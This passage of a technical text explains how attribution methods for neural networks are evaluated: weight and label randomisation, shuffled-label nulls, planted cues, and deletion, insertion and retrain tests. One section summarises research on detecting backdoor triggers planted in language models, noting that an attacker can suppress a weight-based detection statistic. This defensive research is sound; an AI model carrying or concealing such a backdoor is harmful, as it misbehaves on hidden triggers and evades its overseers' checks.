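Unlike simulated data, data from real patients don't come with a known answer. Researchers can still replace everything the network learned with random numbers and see whether the scores change. If the map of an X-ray looks the same afterwards, it can't explain what the network learned.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

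1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for each test image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the maps again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

A variant of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. A method passes if its attribution maps change substantially.

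They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations of the pixels' scores, with and without their signs. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back, failed on every network and dataset. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, also failed on all of them.

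With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The correlation with the original attributions stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the input, so a bright pixel gets a larger absolute score than a dark one even if the gradient is pure noise.

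Maps from random networks can also show outlines without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues showed that, in a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. All pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active units, and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

### Randomising the labels

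In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps are the same, the method can't explain anything about how images relate to labels.

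The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the digit's shape remained, so an analyst could easily have accepted these maps as sensible explanations of a network that had learned nothing about digits.

Until then, researchers had often chosen methods for their visual appeal. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. Viewers who judge a map by its appearance compare it with their own idea of what should matter. If a faulty network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, they would prefer an unfaithful map that outlines the bone to a faithful one that highlights the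 tag.

### Why the verdicts changed

Later work has overturned or qualified several of the 2018 conclusions. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients against an early version of the study. They argued that the method appeared to fail because the study ignored the signs of the attribution scores and counted black pixels, which always score zero with a black baseline and make up about 80% of a typical digit image.

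The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let a share $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and suppose the remaining absolute scores are unrelated. Express ranks as fractions from 0 to 1. The zeros all have rank $p/2$, and the other pixels average $(1+p)/2$. This gap of one half contributes $p(1-p)/4$ to both the covariance and the variance of the ranks. The spread among the other pixels adds $(1-p)^3/12$ to the variance only, so the rank correlation is

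$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

The correlation between two maps is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, even though the maps share only the black pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out and randomised the output layer, the correlation fell to about 0.4 if the signs of the attributions were ignored, and to zero if they were kept. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gives maps whose correlation, ignoring signs, is about the same, at 0.42. Sundararajan and Taly add that this does not show Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

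The outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image. A random network that responds to pen strokes will produce a map of the digit, which is also roughly the correct map for the trained network. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. In another, they paired two photographs and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a different map for a random one. Conversely, the plain gradient passed on photographs, but its maps barely changed in the simulation of brain recordings.

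The order of randomisation matters because starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also proves that strong activations tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equally many strong and weak signals, and each strong signal is at least five times as large as any weak one. If the strong signals add up to a positive total, the weak ones match or exceed it at most about 6% of the time. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. The network's class scores stayed correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should stay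 partly the same.

Their other objection concerns SSIM. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the patches' variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero, so a method that returned random numbers would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how the prediction changed, a kind of test that the next section covers. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

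Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises from the bottom up. This made gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. The other version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity,

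$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A faithful map should become more disordered when the network does.

Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient methods. Every method's attributions changed to some degree, so all the methods passed if the test is treated as pass or fail, including the one that had failed in 2018. But LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below purely random scores. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one repaired version beat the original in all 16 comparisons, but none scored above 0.74, which is hardly reliable enough for choosing an attribution method.

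### Current use

Researchers still run the test, and Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one of the two randomisations in their checklist. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after randomising every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one method's maps before and after randomisation, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is the better guide here because any two smooth, non-negative maps have a high cosine similarity.

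New methods can also fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that attributions from its LRP variant, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised. Some similarity is legitimate because the lower layers were intact, but a nearly perfect match is a warning that the attributions may barely depend on the randomised layers.

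*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares trained networks that plan delivery routes with randomly weighted counterparts to estimate how much of an attribution comes from the architecture. Perturbing the stop with the highest attribution score changed one trained network's decision only about 1.7 times as often as its random counterpart's. For networks with another design, the ratio was about 3.5 or more. Part of the first network's attribution therefore reflects its architecture rather than what it learned.

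### What a pass means

If randomising the weights changes what the network computes, a faithful method's maps must change too, but such a change is far from enough to show that the method is faithful. A method could seed a random number generator with the weights and return the resulting numbers as scores. Its maps would change completely in both tests but reveal nothing about the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) therefore reports sensitivity to the weights separately from faithfulness, which it measures by deleting inputs. But terminology varies, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists weight randomisation as a measure of fidelity.

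Passing the randomisation tests is also no evidence that the scores reflect real relationships between features and labels. Suppose a network has memorised the labels of 60 patients from chance correlations. Its weights differ from random ones, and a network trained on shuffled labels would rely on different chance correlations. The plain gradient could therefore pass both tests, although its ranking would be worthless to a biologist.

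### Shuffled labels as a null distribution

Retraining on shuffled labels many times gives a more useful check for small studies. Let $T$ be a feature's global score in the real network. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains, scores the feature again and repeats this $B$ times to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the shuffled runs that scored at least as high as the real one. If the labels have nothing to do with the features, the real labelling is just one of $B+1$ equally likely ones, and its score comes out on top with probability $1/(B+1)$. That is also the smallest p-value the test can give, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 retrainings and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The added 1 counts the real labelling. Without it, a handful of retrainings could produce a p-value of zero.

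Each retraining has to repeat the whole procedure, including early stopping and any feature selection, with a new seed. If each person contributes many training examples, the researcher must shuffle the labels between people. In Šarčević and Frid's depression data, this means shuffling 140 labels. Shuffling each segment's label separately would make chance scores look smaller than they are.

This null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to all the features together. A small p-value for one gene means that its score is higher than we would expect if nothing in the data predicted the label, but the gene itself may still be unrelated to the label. The heartbeat channel from the section on suppressors is an example. With 60 patients, a linear model fitted to shuffled targets would give this channel a weight that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Its real weight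 is −1, so it would almost certainly get the smallest possible p-value, though it contains no brain signal. The false tags in the cancer microbiome data would also get small p-values, because they did predict the labels.

Early stopping can also halt a network trained on shuffled labels when it has learned almost nothing, which leaves all its scores close to zero. Even a decoy in the real network could then score higher. Dividing each network's scores by their total reduces this problem, and so does adding decoys to the real data, as Reynolds and Pan did.

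Randomising a network's weights provides a different null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses that did not correct for the number of tests found regions that appeared to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's internal activity were correlated with the reviews' sentiment at $p<0.05$.

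A correction for multiple tests removes that result. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not with a random network. The paper therefore recommends routinely testing explanations against randomised networks. This comparison shows whether training produced the effect, while shuffling the labels shows whether the effect came from a link between the features and the labels.

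### Correcting for many features

If a study tests 1,000 unrelated features at a threshold of 0.01, about ten will pass by chance. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of features, which gives a threshold of 0.00005 for each. Reaching that threshold takes 19,999 retrainings.

It takes less computation to keep only the largest score from each shuffled network and compare every real score with these maxima. If no feature is related to the label, the chance that any real score exceeds all of 99 maxima is at most 1%, however many features there are. The features' scores must be on comparable scales, or one noisy feature would supply most of the maxima.

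Researchers who can accept some false positives can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 features share the smallest possible p-value. To keep the rate at 5%, that value must be at most $20\times0.05/1{,}000=0.001$, which takes 999 retrainings. This is often feasible for small networks and a few dozen patients. None of these corrections changes the null hypothesis, so suppressors and artefacts still pass the test.

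### Planting a known cue

Another option is to train a network to rely on a known shortcut and check whether attribution reveals it. The correct answer is fixed before anyone looks at an attribution map, so the map is not judged by how plausible it looks. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution helps people who do not know what the shortcut is.

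The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. As the cue, they added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the cue and measured the share that it then assigned to the class. If the share was above 85%, they treated the network as reliant on the cue. They treated a network as normal if the share was below 10% for every cue and class.

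They then used SSIM to compare maps. The table gives the averages for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Ideal result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map and the tag's true location | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Both networks' maps, images without the tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Both networks' maps, images with the tag | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
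| Normal network's map and the tag's true location | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). In some of these false alarms, the network may have responded to the tag without changing its predicted class. The attribution would then be faithful, but it would still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

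If the images contain no tag, no map can highlight it. The only clue is then a difference from a normal network's map, but users rarely have that map, and a new seed could also produce a difference. The results for stripes were similar. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly on every measure, even for a user who knew what to look for.

Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity in every row, whether high similarity was good or bad, and also for the knees and dogs. This may be partly because SSIM gives low values to noisy maps.

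Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The study warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For the faulty network, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without the warning. SmoothGrad therefore made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

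Attribution is thus better suited to confirming a suspicion than to finding an unknown fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect that a network relies on a visible cue to compute attributions for the class associated with that cue, using images that contain it. Given the false alarms, it also seems wise to repeat the test with a network known to ignore the cue. The cues in these experiments were strong enough to control the prediction, so attribution may work less well for a faint artefact in a small study. Reynolds and Pan's height study comes closer to that case because the artificial variants it planted had much weaker signals.

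### Planted triggers in language models

In language models, the usual planted cue is a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied a version of Integrated Gradients to the links between words in the models' attention heads. Trigger words scored higher in models with a backdoor than in clean ones. But the comparison covered heads whose attention shifts to the trigger, so high scores there are not very surprising. The researchers also already knew which words to examine.

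A component can also score highly without controlling the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a backdoor, a trigger linked to output in French. It scored features from sparse autoencoders by multiplying each feature's gradient by its activation. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper uses this case to warn that a late feature can score highly because it helps write the French text, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. It therefore treats attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that remove or strengthen features.

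Other recent tests trace a backdoor to training examples or suspicious inputs instead of words. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) added the trigger "TY" to 5% of 5,000 training examples and tried to find the altered examples from the model's bad outputs. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly because the altered and clean examples were so similar, while a method that also used the model's internal representations found nearly all the altered ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) flagged inputs that activate a backdoor almost perfectly, even when the trigger was the user's job, which the model had to infer from a biography, rather than a fixed phrase.

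*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) comes closest to the case of an unknown cue, because it searches for the trigger without running the model. It measures how the weights differ from those of a trusted model, computes a statistic for every token in the vocabulary, and standardises it against a population of clean fine-tuned models. These clean models serve as a baseline, as the networks retrained on shuffled labels do, because they show how large the statistic gets without a backdoor. The top-ranked token, out of 49,152 or more, was often part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

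## Tests that remove features

Planting a cue requires training a network specially for the test. To check attributions for an existing network, researchers more often remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Unlike feature ablation, these tests take scores from any attribution method and remove more and more features, from the highest score down.

### Deletion and insertion curves

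Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe two such tests for image classifiers. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of an image from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixels with a constant, such as zero, and record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
3. Replace the next pixels and record the probability again, until nothing of the image is left.
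4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose three genes contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to an output of 0.9. Deleting them in this order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and an area under the curve of 0.32. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and an area of 0.58. Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would therefore give the same area as the true contributions.

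Correct scores do not always produce the best curve. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that ranking features by their Shapley values is optimal for increasing functions of additive models, such as logistic regression, but can be suboptimal for other models. Suppose that a model's output rises by 1 if either or both of two interchangeable genes are present, and by 0.4 if a third gene is present. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Inserting the genes in order of Shapley value gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1.4. Inserting the third gene second gives 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.4, which has a larger area under the curve.

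### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can produce images unlike any in an ordinary training set, such as a photograph with half of its pixels set to grey. If the output drops, the network may have lost information it relied on, or it may be responding unpredictably to a strange image. The replacement can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore use a blurred image as the background for insertion. For deletion they use constant values, because networks can often fill in small blurred regions.

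Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same share of pixels removed reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

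The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, removing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_ix_i$, which favours gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. If it adds random noise, the change depends only on the slope $w_i$, which favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. In the earlier investment example, the \$100,000 investment would rank first if the test used zeros, and the \$1,000 investment would rank first if it used noise.

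Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier, using 11 ways of replacing removed features. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement. The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, as measured inside the network. Methods may therefore score well mostly by quickly making a strange image look normal.

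None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Picard and colleagues improved the trade-off by generating a replacement image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive. Wang and Wang found that removing larger patches instead of single pixels also helps, though it makes the test coarser. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth instead trained the network on images with one patch missing, then compared each patch's attribution score with the drop in output when that patch was removed. The altered images then resemble the training data, but the test applies only to networks trained this way.

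### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an attribution method to score the pixels in every training and test image, then replace the top-scoring pixels with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall a lot. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting.

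On three image collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random removal. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues included a small simulation in the same paper to show why retraining is necessary, but it also shows that retraining changes what the test measures. They generated 16 features that shared a common source of noise, only four of which contained any signal. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without signal at the top. When they removed features in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they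 began removing the informative features.

Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, which is right if the aim is to find features that carry information about the label. But the 12 features are suppressors, which the original model used to cancel the shared noise. The fall in accuracy without retraining correctly showed that the model depended on them. ROAR did not show this dependence because the retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

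### The assumption behind ROAR and the sign of the scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for ROAR's poor results for popular methods in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. They argue that the test relies on the unrealistic assumption that removing the top features leaves almost no information about the label. A network need not use every informative feature, so removing the top features in a faithful ranking can still leave plenty of information about the label.

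Negative scores make this worse. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves in place those that count against the predicted class. Suppose a feature occurs in 20% of the cases in class A and 80% of those in an equally large class B. The network treats it as evidence for B, so its score is positive when the network predicts B and negative when it predicts A. If the network is accurate, removal deletes the feature from the B cases and leaves it in the A cases. The chance that a case with the feature belongs to A then rises from 20% to 100%, and the new network can use this.

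Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the test. In "keep and retrain", they remove the lowest-scoring features and keep the rest, so high accuracy after retraining indicates a good attribution. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed. The figures come from the extended version of the paper (2025). MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two collections contain small photographs.

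| Test and images | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better), MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better), MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep and retrain, STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

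For Integrated Gradients on the digits, the model reached 97.0% accuracy with the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels, 99.0% with the highest-scoring tenth, and 78.6% with a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were informative, but under ROAR, information in the lowest-scoring pixels counts as a failure of the attribution method.

Cai and colleagues also propose a faster version that keeps the top features and retrains only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training data. They estimate it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The retrained network also stays closer to the original, because the earlier layers do not change.

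The evidence for the sign problem is strong, but the evidence that the new test is right is weaker. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to perform best, and they treat that result as support for the test. Wang and Wang call this kind of argument circular, because it uses the methods under test to validate the test. The expectation also failed in Cai and colleagues' own experiment on SwinT, an image transformer, where Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random while a smoothed version did well.

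Keeping the top features may leak information too. The scores are normally computed for the class that the original network predicted, so the new network can learn to recover that prediction from the pattern of remaining pixels. The 99.0% accuracy on the digits is almost exactly the original network's, as we would expect from such a leak, but it could also mean that the scores were very good.

### What a retrained network can use instead

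Suppose two genes always have the same activity and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful method gives that gene the top score. If we remove it and retrain, the new network uses the other gene and accuracy does not change, so ROAR counts the faithful ranking as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are removed. The drop may not come until very late when the signal is as widespread as in Yap and colleagues' tissue samples.

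According to Wang and Wang, ROAR explains the dataset and the type of model more than the particular network. This makes the test better suited to scientific inference than to auditing a model.

A map's ROAR result can also improve after changes that add no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the network or the image. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter improved it in 74. The likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing block. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% with a random half of the pixels removed and 28.2% with one random rectangle of the same area removed.

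*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing the maps from its method improved their ROAR results. The bias may partly explain why VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

Brain recordings, unlike gene tables, have neighbouring time points and electrodes that can be blurred like the pixels of an image. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to recordings from autistic people and a comparison group, and compared the attribution methods with random removal. That comparison is stronger if the random removals match the size and shape of the blocks removed by the attribution method.

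### Removal tests with 60 patients

The image studies had thousands of test cases. In a small medical study, chance can produce a drop as large as the one the researcher is looking for. If a network has a true accuracy of $a$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ test cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 0.8 measured on 60 patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/60}\approx 0.05$. A drop of five percentage points means that three more patients are misclassified. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error at the same accuracy is about 0.002.

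Testing both networks on the same patients helps, because the researcher can then ignore the patients for whom nothing changed. Let $b$ be the number of patients whom only the original network classifies correctly, and $c$ the number whom only the retrained network does. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b=6$ and $c=3$, the drop is 0.05 and its standard error is also 0.05. Even if $b=3$ and $c=0$, all three changes would go the same way, in either direction, a quarter of the time by chance. If 10% of patients changed one way and 5% the other, a study would need about 460 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

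Measuring at many removal levels adds little information, because the same 60 patients produce every point on the curve. Retraining also adds noise. In Cai and colleagues' tests with full retraining, accuracy across five retrained networks had a standard deviation of up to 1.8 percentage points.

Researchers often respond by repeating the whole procedure on many random divisions of the patients into training and test sets. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the accuracy from one split and $\rho$ the correlation between the accuracies from two splits. The average over $R$ splits then has variance

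$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{R}\right).$$

Adding splits shrinks only the second term. As a rough rule, $\rho$ is the share of patients in each test set. With 300 patients and test sets of 60, $\rho$ is about 0.2, so 100 splits reduce the standard error from 0.052 to about 0.024. Treating the splits as independent would give 0.005, which would make noise look like a clear result. With unlimited splits, the standard error would approach 0.023, the same as for testing each of the 300 patients once. If the study has only 60 patients, the standard error cannot get below 0.05, however the patients are divided.

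Repeated splits average out the chance effects of a single split and, if each uses a new random seed, much of the variation from training. They also show how much the result depends on the split and the seed. They cannot correct for unrepresentative patients, a laboratory artefact in all the samples, redundant features or information that leaks through the pattern of removals. The network that provides the scores must also be trained from scratch on each training set, because a network trained on the test patients' labels can leak them into the test through its scores.

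### Rankings built to pass the test

If the area under the curve measures how good a ranking is, an algorithm can search for the ranking with the best area. Wang and Wang did this separately for each image, starting from a random order and repeatedly swapping patches. Finding the exact optimum is infeasible in general, but their approximate solutions scored better than existing attribution methods. They used these rankings mainly to study what makes a ranking score well on the deletion test.

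Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce such rankings directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the original network unchanged. For each training image, the second network reads the original network's internal activity and scores every pixel. The method then keeps the top $k$ pixels, with $k$ chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred version of the image. Training rewards the second network when the original class keeps a high probability. Because every value of $k$ is equally likely, the average reward equals the area under the insertion curve.

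Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and evaluated it on 1,000 others, using four image classifiers. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the attribution method RISE along with their tests. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and averages the visible parts, weighted by the classifier's output. NEMt is an earlier method that, like Ra-NEM, trains a second network.

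| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the best average, 0.494. The next best, 0.455, came from a method that ran on only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. It took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE. Five retrained versions of Ra-NEM for ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602.

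These results show that Ra-NEM learned to order pixels so that removing or restoring them changes the output quickly, even on new images. A version for ConvNeXt trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros and blurring, so the method also works with replacements it was not trained on.

The scores do not prove that the top pixels are the ones the classifier uses in the intact image. Ra-NEM trains on partly erased images, and its second network can detect the predicted class from the classifier's internal activity. That network could therefore learn to leave visible whatever shape best produces the class on a blank background, as with the balloon. Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights, but this does not rule out the problem, because randomising the weights also changes the second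 network's input. They also found that Ra-NEM changed the prediction by erasing fewer pixels than RISE, but that is another removal test. Planting a known cue would be a more independent check.

A single ranking of features may also fail to describe the classifier. For example, two features might raise the output by 1 together but do nothing alone, while a third raises it by 0.3. The third is then the best single feature, but the other two are the best pair, so no ranking selects the best features at both sizes. Møller and colleagues assume in their theory that this does not happen. They concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who presents a single importance map also makes it.

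Researchers can also raise the score by changing the model instead of the ranking. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the predictor so that its explanations score higher on the insertion and deletion tests. The higher score then applies to the new model, which may be easier to explain but may differ from the one a hospital already uses.

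A small study would struggle to train a method like Ra-NEM, since 60 patients are far fewer than 10,000 images. If a network has memorised chance correlations in 60 patients, removing the features involved will still make its output drop sharply, so the deletion curve will look excellent.
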